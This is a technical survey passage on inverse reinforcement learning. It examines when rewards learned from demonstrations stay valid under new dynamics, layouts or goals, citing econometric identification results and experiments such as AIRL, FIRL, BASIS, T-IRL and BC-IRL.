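Economists need to predict behaviour under conditions nobody has observed, such as a new tax, and they call these predictions counterfactuals. Lucas argued in 1976 that patterns in past behaviour are a poor guide, because people's decision rules change when policy changes. Cao and colleagues cite this critique as a reason to look for the actual rewards. But rewards estimated from past choices have the same ambiguity, and Cao and colleagues note that Magnac and Thesmar published a similar result in 2002.

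Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, ask which predictions survive the ambiguity. A counterfactual is identified if every payoff function that fits the data predicts the same behaviour. Choose a reference action J. For any other action a, the vectors of payoffs over all states satisfy

r_a = A_a r_J + b_a, with A_a = (I − γP_a)(I − γP_J)⁻¹

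where I is the identity matrix, P_a contains the transition probabilities under action a, and b_a follows from the observed choices. The payoffs of J are free, and the rest follow from them. This is the formula of Cao and colleagues with v eliminated, since choosing the payoffs of J amounts to choosing v.

If only the transitions change, behaviour under the new transitions is identified exactly when every matrix A_a stays the same, as Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, and Norets and Tang, had proved in 2014. Few changes of interest meet this condition, so an economist generally can't predict the new behaviour from choices made under the old transitions. From those choices, the economist can recover only the difference between the long-run payoffs of always taking action a and always taking action J, calculated with the old transitions.

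However, adding known amounts to the payoffs is safe. For example, with the advantage as the learned reward, the toll of 4 on the road from B to G gives the route through B a score of −3.6 and the route through C a score of −0.9, so the driver correctly chooses C. A reward learned from a single environment is therefore more reliable when somebody adds a known payment than when the dynamics change.

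Economists usually remove the ambiguity by normalising, which means setting the payoff of one action to zero in every state. This makes the estimate unique, but it's correct only if that action's true payoff is zero. In the road network, we could set the reward to zero for the road to C and the single roads out of B, C and D. The driver's odds at A then imply a reward of 0.9 for the road to B. On the diverted map, a driver with this reward loops and collects 0.9 on every lap.

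Kalouptsidi and colleagues show the consequences with a simulated firm that decides each period whether to be active in a market. The firm pays an entry cost to start and a fixed cost while it continues, and it receives a scrap value when it leaves. They estimated the model twice from the firm's exact choice probabilities, once with the scrap value set to zero and once with the fixed cost set to zero. The last four rows show the probability that the firm enters when demand is low.

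| | True model | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Entry before any change | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Entry with a subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Entry with a 10% cut in the entry cost | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| Entry with new demand transitions | 87.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% |

A fixed subsidy of 0.9 and a 10% cut in the entry cost are the same policy in the true model. Both wrong models correctly predict the effect of the subsidy. The model without a scrap value predicts that the percentage cut will reduce entry, because its entry cost has the wrong sign and the cut acts as a tax. The model without a fixed cost predicts that the firm will enter almost every time, because 10% of its inflated entry cost is a large sum.

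The last row is consistent with the result about transitions because it depends on extra assumptions. The firm can't influence demand, and the economists know its operating profit at each level of demand from price and quantity data. The unknown costs don't vary with demand, so the change affects only payoffs that are already identified. The last row's result wouldn't hold for a change in the part of the state that the firm controls. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki tried such a change in a similar model with the scrap value set to zero, and their predictions went in the wrong direction.

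Kalouptsidi and colleagues also tested a normalisation on real data about whether US farmers plant crops. An earlier model by Scott had set the switching costs of leaving land unplanted to zero. To avoid this assumption, Kalouptsidi and colleagues used resale prices of farmland to measure the farmers' value function, then calculated the payoffs from it with the Bellman equation. For land that had been in crops the year before, the payoff that Scott had set to zero came out at about −$2,380 per acre, and the data were inconsistent with his restrictions. Both versions predicted the same long-run response of land use to crop returns. They predicted different responses to a rise in the cost of replanting, such as a fertiliser tax might cause, and in some cases the responses were in opposite directions.

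Unlike land, most experts' value functions have no market price. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues therefore look for the range of outcomes compatible with the observed choices rather than a single answer.

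## Reward features that keep their meaning under new dynamics

Most reward learners store weights on a short list of features rather than a separate number for every step. This rules out many of the shaped rewards that would otherwise fit the demonstrations, because few of them are weighted sums of the listed features. Features also let a reward transfer to a new problem, because each weight belongs to a property, such as "enters G" or "turns left", and an agent can apply the weight wherever it can measure that property. Chen, Monfort and colleagues write in *Adversarial Inverse Optimal Control for General Imitation Learning Losses and Embodiment Transfer* that a reward over abstract properties can generalise to new decision processes whose states and actions have a similar description, whereas copied policies often generalise poorly when the process changes.

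### The premises of the transfer argument

Written out in full, the argument that such a reward transfers has five premises:

1. The expert's reward is a function of the features.
2. Every feature has a value in the new environment.
3. Each feature means the same thing there.
4. No feature contains the old dynamics.
5. The learner found the right weights, or a positive multiple of them.

If all five premises hold, the learned reward scores every step in the new environment as the expert would. An agent that knows the new dynamics can then plan with this reward as if the expert had written it. The road network shows what happens when a premise fails.

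Suppose gravel lowers the expert's reward by 4, but the old map has no gravel and the learner's only feature is "enters G". Nothing in the demonstrations suggests that a feature is missing. If the road from B to G later turns to gravel, the effect is the same as that of the earlier toll of 4, and the long route becomes better. The short route still scores higher under the learned reward, so the driver takes it.

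A feature may be undefined in the new environment. If one feature is the number of lanes and a ferry replaces the road from B to G, the programmer still has to enter a value for the ferry. Entering zero exempts the ferry from any penalty for narrow roads, regardless of the expert's preferences about ferries.

A feature may also still have a value in a new problem but mean something different there. For example, a learner could recognise the goal town by the red sign at its entrance. On a map where red signs warn of roadworks, a driver following the learned reward would head for the roadworks.

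A reward with the wrong weights can fail on a new map even when its features keep their meaning. "Enters B" and "enters G" mean the same thing on every map. With only these two features, a soft expert's odds at A give one equation for their weights, b + 0.09g = 0.9. The true weights, b = 0 and g = 10, satisfy it, but so do b = 0.9 and g = 0. The second pair has the same effect as the normalised reward in the previous section, so the driver loops forever once the road out of B leads back to A.

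### A feature that contains the old map

On the old map, the feature "enters a town one step from G" applies to B and D. The route through B enters B at once, for a total of 1, and the route through C enters D a step later, for a total of 0.9. With a weight of 9, the totals become 9 and 8.1, exactly the values under the true reward. So no number of demonstrations on the old map, even from a soft expert, could distinguish this feature from "enters G".

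The difference appears when the road out of B leads back to A. A driver who still has B and D on the list then enters B on every second step, and the total is 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26.

| Feature, with a weight of 1 | Looping between A and B | Route through C | What the driver does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters G | 0 | 0.81 | goes through C |
| Enters a town one step from G, by the old map | 5.26 | 0.9 | loops |
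| Enters a town one step from G, by the new map | 0 | 0.9 | goes through C |

Recomputing the feature repairs the mistake, because only D is now one step from G. But to recompute it, the driver needs to know where the new roads lead. An agent that plans with a map needs that information anyway. An agent that learns by trial and error has no map. It can tell when it has entered G, but it must explore the roads out of a town before it can tell whether that town is one step from G.

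Recomputing doesn't always help, either. Suppose the roadworks leave the road from B to G open and add a road from B back to A. B is still one step from G, so the driver gets 5.26 for looping and 1 for completing the trip, and never arrives. The expert wanted to reach G, and the feature "entering B" was a reliable sign of that only because B had a single exit. The expert's reward never depended on entering B, although it appeared to on the old map.

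### Sorting common features

A reward feature keeps its meaning when the dynamics change if an agent can measure it on the step it has just taken, without predicting where other steps would lead. It may still lose its meaning when the layout changes.

| Feature | What the agent needs to measure it | If the dynamics change | If the layout changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain type | a view of the ground | keeps its meaning | keeps its meaning on familiar kinds of ground |
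| Contact with an object | a sensor reading | keeps its meaning | keeps its meaning |
| Speed | a sensor reading | keeps its meaning | keeps its meaning |
| Position | coordinates | keeps its meaning | misleads if the goal or a hazard has moved |
| Straight-line distance to the goal | the positions of agent and goal | keeps its meaning | needs the new positions |
| Time to arrival | a route and the speed along it | needs new planning | needs new planning |
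| Collision risk | a forecast of how everything nearby will move | needs a new forecast | needs a new forecast |

Some entries depend on how the designer describes the problem. Speed keeps its meaning when it is read from a sensor. A penalty on throttle position may have the same effect in the training car, but with a stronger engine the same throttle position gives a different speed. Distance to the goal depends only on two positions if it is measured in a straight line, but it depends on the map, like "one step from G", if it is measured along the roads.

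A feature can keep its meaning under new dynamics even though its learned weight no longer applies. Suppose an expert avoids ice only because the car skids on it. A learner that sees only the avoidance puts a penalty on ice. With studded tyres the expert would drive across the ice, but the learned reward would still penalise doing so. The penalty is in effect a small value function, because it summarises what usually happened after the old car drove onto ice. The expert's own reward concerned skidding or crashing, and a learner with those features could have worked out when ice matters.

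Designers can often replace a feature that forecasts an event with the event itself. For example, they can penalise collisions heavily, rather than collision risk, and let the planner estimate the risk under the current dynamics. The planner then has to look far enough ahead to predict collisions. A forecast feature saves that computation but goes out of date when the dynamics change, as stored values do. Expert demonstrations also contain few collisions, so the learner has to infer the size of the penalty from the effort the expert makes to avoid them.

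### Rewards carried to new terrain and new destinations

Legged robots provide a well-known example of a reward that transferred. A robot on rough ground has to choose where to put each foot. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes 2011 work in which Zucker and colleagues recovered a cost function from expert demonstrations and used it to plan a four-legged robot's footsteps. Learning the cost function allowed the planning strategy to generalise to different terrains. According to *Learning locomotion over rough terrain using terrain templates* (2009), researchers had typically described the reward of a foothold as a weighted sum of terrain features. This helps on new ground because a feature such as steepness means the same thing on any hillside, whereas a value stored for a particular rock is useless elsewhere.

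In this example the ground changed, but the robot could change instead. If it carried a heavy load, it might slip on slopes where it used to stand safely, even though the slope under its foot would be the same. Its learned penalties on slopes would then have the same weakness as the penalty on ice.

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) modelled the roads around Pittsburgh as a deterministic MDP with over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions at intersections as actions. They collected GPS data for 12 weeks from 25 taxi drivers, who covered more than 100,000 miles. They split the recordings into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too cyclic or too noisy. They used a fifth of the remaining trips for learning and 7,403 for testing.

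The reward had 22 features, which recorded how many miles of a route fell into each category of road type, speed and number of lanes, and how often the driver went straight or turned left, right, hard left or hard right. Each destination was an end state, so trips to different places were slightly different MDPs. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that the weights did not depend on the destination, so they could learn one set of weights from all the trips. They expressed the result in seconds, and also learned a fixed cost of 1.4 seconds per road segment, which discourages routes made up of many short roads.

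They predicted the route of each test trip from its start and destination, then compared it with the route the driver took. The second column shows the average share of the distance that the two routes had in common.

| Model | Distance in common | Trips with at least 90% in common |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
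| Action-based model, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 78.79% | 52.98% |

The first model has no learned weights and assumes, fairly accurately, that drivers want to save time. Learning the reward from the drivers improved on it by 6.4 percentage points. The learned reward has a larger advantage over stored values, though the study did not measure it. A value function for this network needs a separate set of 300,000 numbers, one per segment, for each destination. The learned reward uses the same 22 weights and the same reward for each segment, whatever the destination.

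The choice between the last two models affects whether the learner finds the right weights. Both assume that better choices are exponentially more likely, but the maximum entropy model applies this to whole routes, while the action-based model applies it to each choice of road. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two of them share their first road. In the maximum entropy model, drivers take each route a third of the time. In the action-based model, drivers choose between the two first roads, so they take the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. A learner that uses the wrong model will adjust the weights to fit the drivers' actual frequencies, and the resulting errors will carry over with the reward to the next map.

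Training and testing used the same roads and varied only the starts and destinations, so the results don't measure how well the weights would work in another city. Most of the features exist in any city, but some of the weights probably reflect Pittsburgh's dynamics. For example, the penalty for a left turn likely includes the wait for a gap in oncoming traffic. In a country that drives on the left, drivers wait before right turns instead, so the learned weights would penalize the wrong turns.

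### Features built from simpler ones

Ziebart and colleagues chose their features by hand. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) describes FIRL, a method that builds features from a large collection of simple components. It selects components that are relevant to the expert's behaviour and joins them by logical conjunctions. In driving, for example, a feature could be "is in the right lane and is going fast", which a weighted sum of "right lane" and "fast" can't express.

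FIRL was tested on a simulated highway with two experts. The "lawful" expert does not speed in the right lane, and the "outlaw" slows down near police cars. Videos show the learned policies on a new stretch of highway. The table gives the share of actions each method predicted wrongly and its policy's average speed.

| Method | Lawful: errors | Lawful: speed | Outlaw: errors | Outlaw: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
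| Expert | 0% | 2.410 | 0% | 2.375 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 2.314 | 24.2% | 2.376 |
| Boosted features, starting from speed | 24.1% | 2.410 | 24.8% | 2.538 |
| Maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 1.068 | 27.2% | 1.056 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 1.054 | 39.3% | 1.055 |
| Random | 42.7% | 1.053 | 41.4% | 1.053 |

The methods that had to assign a weight to every feature did poorly because of the irrelevant ones. Maximum margin planning drove a short distance and then slowed to the lowest speed, and Abbeel and Ng's method did little better than chance. The boosting method in the third row also constructs features, and Levine and colleagues helped it by supplying a speed feature that they knew to be relevant. It matched the lawful expert's average speed to three decimals, but the videos show it speeding at times in the right lane, and its outlaw policy often speeds near police cars. It had learned that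 the experts drive fast but had not learned when they avoid doing so, which would matter a great deal on a highway with more police.

Levine and colleagues write that their features can move the reward to any new environment "on which the component features are well defined". That condition only requires every feature to have a value there. The feature "is one step from G" is well defined on any map of the road network, but a reward that used it still led the driver into a loop.

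*Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, a later paper also by Levine, Popović and Koltun, replaces conjunctions with smooth functions. Its method treats the reward as an unknown function of the features and assumes that states with similar features have similar rewards, so a state on a new map gets its reward from the known states it most resembles. The method also learns how much each feature matters to this similarity, so two states that differ only in irrelevant features get nearly the same reward. The researchers note that if the reward of each state were chosen only to make the demonstrations as likely as possible, the result would be unlikely to have any meaningful structure and could not be transferred to a new set of states.

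The main test used a 32-by-32 grid with coloured objects scattered over it. The agent can move or stay put, and 30% of the time it moves in a random direction. The features are the straight-line distances to the nearest object of each colour. The true reward is positive when the agent is within three cells of one colour and two cells of another, and negative when it is near only the first. The other colours don't affect the reward. After learning on one grid, the method had to find good policies on four new grids with the objects in different places.

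With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, the Gaussian-process rewards performed as well as the true reward, and they still did well as the number of colours rose to 12. Maximum entropy IRL did worse because it assumes the reward is a weighted sum of distances, which can't express the true reward. FIRL also did worse, probably because it assumes a perfect expert and the demonstrations contained mistakes. The movement rule was the same on every grid, so these results are good evidence that a reward learned from the right features transfers to new layouts, but not that it transfers to new dynamics.

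### Features learned from other tasks

An agent might also learn its features by practising. Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine (2022) point out in *Basis for Intentions* that people infer each other's goals from very little behaviour because they know which goals are plausible. For example, someone walking towards a wall is more likely to want to turn off the light than to reach a random point.

The BASIS algorithm first trains an agent by ordinary reinforcement learning on several tasks with known rewards. One network learns features φ and a separate weight vector w for each task, so that φ · w predicts the task's reward. Another learns the successor features ψ, the discounted totals of φ, so that ψ · w gives the Q-values. When an expert then demonstrates a new goal, the agent keeps φ fixed and searches for the w that explains the demonstrations, starting from the ψ it has learned and adjusting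 it during the search. Because φ is fixed, inferring the new reward requires finding only a short vector instead of a whole reward function.

Abdulhai and colleagues tested BASIS on a gridworld, a highway and a roundabout. BASIS inferred rewards accurately from fewer than 100 trajectories. It was up to 10 times more accurate than IRL methods that also had pre-training, and earned up to 15 times as much true reward as imitation methods.

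All the tasks share the same states and dynamics. If the dynamics changed, the agent would have to relearn ψ, and φ might not keep its meaning. The network computes φ from the state and the action, so it can represent "enters G" as "takes the road out of B or D", the representation that failed when the road was diverted. Pre-training on tasks with different dynamics would reveal this mistake, because the same road would lead to G in some tasks but not in others.

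### Features shared by several environments

Gui and Doshi (2025), in *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, change the dynamics by disabling some of the legs of two simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. The learner watches experts in two source environments with different legs disabled, then must train a robot with yet another set disabled. Gui and Doshi reason that the legs have to move differently in each case but the torso moves in much the same way, so a reward based on the torso should transfer.

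One encoder network compresses the states from both sources into a short vector, without any instruction to focus on the torso. A separate decoder for each source reconstructs the original states from that vector. Each decoder can supply the details specific to its own environment, so the vector can mostly represent what the two environments share. The learner trains a classifier to distinguish the expert from the robot using this vector alone, and adjusts the reward according to the result.

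They compared their method, T-IRL, with three others: AIRL, the adversarial method of Fu and colleagues; f-IRL, which matches how often the expert visits each state; and I2L, an imitation method for learners whose dynamics differ from the expert's. The table shows the true reward the trained robots earned.

| | HalfCheetah, two sources | HalfCheetah, new | Ant, two sources | Ant, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
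| AIRL | 2,574 and 1,577 | 2,684 | 1,918 and 1,416 | 947 |
| f-IRL | 3,253 and 3,523 | 3,582 | 2,456 and 1,146 | 1,598 |
| I2L | 4,396 and 4,519 | 4,513 | 2,831 and 2,787 | 2,585 |
| T-IRL | 4,404 and 4,359 | 4,746 | 2,714 and 2,937 | 2,918 |
| Expert | 5,052 and 5,499 | 7,590 | 3,312 and 3,304 | 5,554 |

T-IRL did best in both new environments. Gui and Doshi consider the transfer successful because its scores there match or exceed its scores in the source environments. However, the experts also earned much more in the new environments, which suggests those environments were easier. T-IRL earned between 79% and 89% of the expert's reward in the source environments, but only 63% with HalfCheetah and 53% with Ant in the new ones.

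One explanation is that T-IRL learned to reward moving like the source experts rather than moving fast. A robot with that reward would do about as well in the new environment as in the old ones, even if its legs allowed it to do better, and this is roughly what happened. In that case, the torso is a good feature, but T-IRL learned the wrong function of it. The reward might also still depend on the legs, because it takes the whole state as input and the short vector only guides the training.

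In another test, a robot arm that had learned from demonstrations of feeding people had to scratch an itch on someone's forearm. T-IRL scored −3.8 on average, compared with −1.2 for the expert and −10.1 for I2L. The goal changed more than the dynamics did. The simulator also gave the robot a true reward at the end of an attempt, such as 10 points for successful feeding, so the robot did not rely only on the learned reward.

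### New starting points and goals

A reward may fail to transfer even if the dynamics stay the same. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *BC-IRL* that maximum-entropy methods tend to reward only being near the demonstrated states, unless someone gives them suitable features. In a simple example, an agent has five steps to reach the centre of a plane, and four demonstrations approach the centre from different sides. AIRL learned a reward shaped like an X, high along the four paths and low elsewhere, which gives no guidance to an agent that starts between the arms.

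BC-IRL evaluates a reward by the policy it produces. The agent explores and improves its policy slightly under the current reward. The learner then compares the policy's actions with the expert's, calculates how a slightly different reward would have changed the improvement, and adjusts the reward to bring the policy closer to the expert's. Because the agent explores beyond the demonstrations, the reward has to be informative there too. In the example, BC-IRL learned a smooth, bowl-shaped reward centred on the goal, which in effect captures the feature "distance to the goal".

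From new starting points, agents trained on BC-IRL's reward ended 0.04 from the goal on average, compared with 0.53 for AIRL's reward and 0.36 for exact maximum entropy IRL's. But agents trained three times as long on AIRL's reward got to within 0.08. AIRL's reward is highest near the goal, so a good enough planner using it would end up near the goal. BC-IRL's reward was better mainly because agents could learn from it faster.

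A bowl-shaped reward reduces the planning needed, much as a value function does, and it may become outdated in the same way. In a version of the task with an obstacle in front of the goal, BC-IRL had to learn an asymmetric reward. That reward probably encodes how to get around that particular obstacle, which would be misleading if the obstacle moved.

Szot and colleagues also compared transferring a reward with transferring a policy, which few studies do directly. A simulated Fetch arm with seven joints had to bring its hand within 10 centimetres of a goal. The goals in the 100 demonstrations lay within a cube with sides of 0.2 metres, and the test goals lay within larger cubes. Some agents used the transferred reward to train a new policy in the test setting, while others used the transferred policy without further training. The table gives success rates.

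| Side of the test cube | BC-IRL, reward | AIRL, reward | BC-IRL, policy | AIRL, policy | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 100% | 96% | 94% | 89% | 86% |
| 0.4 m | 100% | 94% | 70% | 57% | 56% |
| 0.55 m | 76% | 34% | 48% | 38% | 35% |

For moderate changes, both rewards transferred much better than any policy. Some of that advantage comes from the additional training that a reward both allows and requires. In the largest cube, AIRL's reward did slightly worse than AIRL's own policy even with this training, so a reward that does not describe the task outside the demonstrations can be worse than no reward.

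### How much the designer supplies

Critics can object that features independent of the dynamics are most of what the learner was supposed to find. In the road network, supplying "enters G" as the only feature already tells the learner the goal. A strictly optimal driver takes the same route for any positive weight on that feature, so the learner gets only the weight's sign from the demonstrations.

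Researchers who build such systems partly agree. *Learning locomotion over rough terrain using terrain templates* reports that designing terrain features takes significant effort, and proposes using height maps of the ground under each foothold instead. Abdulhai and colleagues write that effective IRL often depends heavily on good features, and that much earlier work built in prior knowledge by hand.

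The objection is weaker for the taxi drivers. Listing lanes, speed limits and turns takes little insight, and road databases already contain them. The demonstrations showed how many extra seconds a taxi driver would drive to avoid a hard left turn, which nobody could have written down. The same list of features also works for every driver and destination. Features save the most work when they are easy to name but hard to weigh against each other, as in driving, and the least when naming the right feature solves the problem.

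A designer could avoid choosing features by including everything the agent can measure. The expert's reward is then more likely to be a function of the features, but the weights become harder to find, as the highway experiment showed. With one feature for every state and action, the reward is a table again, with all of the original ambiguity. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) uses an algorithm to select features from a set of polynomials. Selection can remove irrelevant features, but demonstrations from the old road map alone provide no basis for preferring "enters G" to "enters a town one step from G". Someone has to build in the knowledge that the roads may change, or supply demonstrations from a map where they have changed.

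The learned features also depend on choices people made. BASIS needs a set of training tasks with rewards, and T-IRL needs source environments that differ in the ways that will matter later. If both source robots had the same legs disabled, training would not lead the encoder to leave the legs out of its features.

Chen and colleagues take another approach to learners whose bodies differ from the demonstrator's, such as a robot imitating a slower one that can walk over barriers. They use features only to describe what the demonstrator did under its own dynamics. The learner then chooses a policy under its own dynamics that stays as close as possible to the demonstrator's states, assuming the worst case among all demonstrator behaviors that match these features. This avoids treating the inferred reward as correct in the new setting. However, the designer has to supply a loss function that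 measures how bad each departure from the demonstrator would be, and some departures are unavoidable for a robot that can't cross the barrier.

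## Restricting the learned reward to states

Finding good features takes knowledge of the task. A cruder restriction that takes much less knowledge is to let the learned reward be any function of the current state, but not of the action or the next state. Fu and colleagues built adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) around such state-only rewards, and AIRL is the usual baseline in later work on reward transfer.

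### The classifier in AIRL

Like GAIL, AIRL trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from the learner's. In GAIL, once the policy matches the expert's, the optimal classifier outputs one half for every step. It then contains no information about the task, so only the policy can be transferred.

AIRL's classifier, which we met earlier, includes the learner's current policy π:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / ( exp f(s, a) + π(a | s) )

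In each round, the learner collects trajectories with π, adjusts f so that D is high on the expert's steps and low on its own, and then improves π using the reward log D − log(1 − D). Substituting the formula for D gives f(s, a) − log π(a | s). The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, so π learns to maximise f plus an entropy bonus. This is the soft forward problem with f as the reward, but the learner doesn't have to solve it fully before changing f again.

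When training converges, D is one half everywhere, as in GAIL, but here that requires exp f to equal π, so f becomes the soft advantage. This means f keeps the information about the task, but in the form that made the driver loop after the diversion.

### Learning a reward and a value function together

Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two learned functions:

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

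AIRL's classifier uses the expression g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), where g and h are learned functions of the state. If the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, the expert's advantage has the same form, r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). The classifier is then exactly right when g is the true reward r and h is the value function V. AIRL keeps only g for transfer, since h holds values from the old environment. In the new environment, the agent trains a new policy with g as its reward.

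The road network's reward of 10 for entering G depends on the next state, so we have to restate it in terms of the current state. Suppose the driver stays at G after arriving and earns 1.11 at every step there. This is worth 11.1 on arrival and 10 one step earlier, so the values of the other towns don't change. The table shows this reward next to another that explains the same soft driver's behavior.

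| Town | True reward g | Its values h | Another reward g | Its values h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 9.34 | 0 | 1.24 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 1.11 | 11.11 | 0 | 0 |

Both pairs give f = −0.34 for the road from A to B, −1.24 for the road from A to C, and 0 for every other step, so the classifier can't distinguish the pairs. But the second reward function rewards the driver only for being in B. If the road out of B leads back to A, a driver who plans with this reward loops forever. A state-only reward can therefore fail to transfer too.

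### Which states the expert's choices connect

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward *disentangled* with respect to a set of dynamics if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under all of them. Their Theorem 5.1 guarantees this for all dynamics if both rewards depend only on the state and the training environment meets a *decomposability condition*. The condition is that all states are linked, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

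The road network fails this test. A leads to B and C, so those two are linked, but every other town has only one way out and creates no links. If the driver could also wait in any town, the network would pass. A would lead to A, B and C; B to B and G; C to C and D; and D to D and G, so all five towns would be linked.

To see why links matter, let δ(s) = V(s) − h(s). Since f must equal the advantage, any alternative reward satisfies

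g(s) = r(s) + γδ(s′) − δ(s)

The left side doesn't depend on where the driver goes next, so δ must be the same for all towns that the driver can reach from s. In the original network, this requires only that δ(B) = δ(C), and in the table both are 9. With waiting allowed, δ must be the same everywhere, so g differs from r only by a constant. Intuitively, we can infer how much better it is to be at G from how rarely the driver waits at B.

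Fu and colleagues write that adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the optimal policy. That is true if the agent collects rewards forever, but not if trips end. Suppose the trip ends at G with a single reward of 11.1, and the learned reward is 2 too high in every town. On the diverted map, looping earns 20 in total and the trip through C earns about 15, so the driver loops. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arnob, 2020) deals with this kind of bias by also learning a reward for the time after an episode ends. If the extra 2 continued after arrival, the trip through C would be worth 28.1, more than looping.

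The proof of Theorem 5.1 also has a gap when transitions are random. It shows that the average of δ over the next states must be the same for every action, then concludes that δ itself is the same in all those states. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Zhou, 2024) gives an example with three states. The agent never leaves either outer state, and from the middle state it moves to each of the three with probability 1/3. The middle state links all three, so the theorem's condition holds. But if the agent has no choice of action, every reward is consistent with its behaviour.

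Zhang and Zhou propose a different condition, rank(P − I) = N − 1, where P contains the transition probabilities under the expert's policy, I is the identity matrix and N is the number of states. Their example has rank 1 instead of the required 2. This condition isn't sufficient either, because the original road network has the required rank of 4 and the reward for being in B still explains the driver's behavior. Comparisons between actions restrict the reward, but P discards them because it averages over the expert's actions.

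The proof requires that any function δ satisfying (P_a − P_b)δ = 0 for every pair of actions a and b be constant. With deterministic dynamics, this condition is equivalent to all states being linked.

### Whether a transferable reward must be state-only

According to the converse, Theorem 5.2, a reward r′(s, a, s′) that is disentangled for all dynamics can depend only on the state. Potential shaping is a counterexample. Adding a shaping term computed from the observed next state to a state-only reward preserves its optimal policies under any dynamics, but the resulting reward also depends on the next state.

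The proof in the appendix uses a narrower kind of reward, a table indexed by state and action. An agent at a start state can take one action to a good state or another to a bad state, and then returns. The true reward is 1 for the good state and −1 for the bad one. The learned reward gives 1 for taking the first action and −1 for taking the second, which leads to the same behaviour. If the two actions swap destinations, an agent with the learned reward keeps taking the first action and ends up in the bad state. If the learned reward had instead been 1 for arriving in the good state and −1 for arriving in the bad one, with matching corrections on the way back, the agent would still have gone to the good state after the swap.

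So the theorem is false for rewards that depend on the next state, but it is true for rewards r′(s, a) when the true reward is state-only. The proof uses dynamics under which all actions in a state lead to the same next state. Under the true reward, all actions are then equally good. If r′ gave one action a higher reward than another, it would make that action better and change the optimal policy.

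This also means that discarding h isn't necessary. Since f is g plus potential shaping, an agent could use f instead of g as long as γ stays the same. However, the old h could slow learning by drawing the agent towards a route that is now closed.

### Random problems, a moved wall and disabled legs

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on randomly generated MDPs with 16 states and 4 actions, where the agent earned a reward of 1 whenever it acted in state 0. AIRL recovered this reward when g depended only on the state, but recovered a shaped advantage when g could also depend on the action. They then drew new transition probabilities and planned with each reward. The state-only reward gave optimal behaviour, while the state-action reward did only slightly better than random actions. Random problems of this size favour AIRL because comparing the actions gives 48 equations for the 15 unknown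 differences in δ, so nearly always only constant solutions remain.

In the second test, agents had to move a point to a goal in a small maze. The way around the wall was on the left during training and on the right during testing. Only agents trained on AIRL's state-only reward reached the goal consistently. Agents that used the state-action rewards or GAIL's policy took the old path, which was now blocked.

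The third test used a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run forwards. Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled its two front legs, so it needed a new gait. It learned to turn its body and crawl with its hind legs when given AIRL's state-only reward, but failed to move forwards with the other methods, including state-action AIRL. The table includes GAN-GCL, an earlier adversarial method that classifies whole trajectories.

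| What was transferred to the disabled ant | Score |
|---|---|
| GAIL, policy | −58.8 |
| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| True reward | 315.5 |

AIRL transferred something useful, but its score was only about 41% of the score from training on the true reward. GAN-GCL did badly even with a state-only reward, which is not surprising since it had trouble learning the original task.

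AIRL may have succeeded here partly because g was simple, as well as because it ignored the action. In the maze and ant experiments, g was a linear function of the state variables, and only h was a neural network. If the state includes the ant's forward speed, "run forwards" is already nearly a linear reward, and a linear function can represent little else.

### Later tests of state-only rewards

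Arnob combined AIRL with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses old experience and so needs fewer new samples. The state-only reward transferred to the maze with the moved wall, although results varied a lot between runs. Starting each attempt from a random state along an expert's path improved the results and made them vary less, so part of the difficulty was exploration. The reward failed to transfer to the disabled ant. Arnob suggests that the leg lengths may have favoured Fu and colleagues' version.

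*f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) learns a state-only reward without a second network for h. It trains a policy on the current reward and estimates how much more often the expert visits each state than the policy does. It then raises the reward along trajectories through states the policy visits too rarely. Its theoretical guarantee builds on Theorem 5.1, so it needs the same conditions on the environment.

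On the disabled ant, f-IRL scored 141.1, and maximum entropy IRL with a state-only reward scored 145.5. Ni and colleagues list the same scores for AIRL and the true reward as Fu and colleagues, but they used a different training algorithm, so the small differences between the methods' scores mean little. (The −29.9 they list for GAIL is its score in the maze, not on the ant.) More importantly, three different algorithms with state-only rewards all got the ant moving, which suggests that the restriction itself helps.

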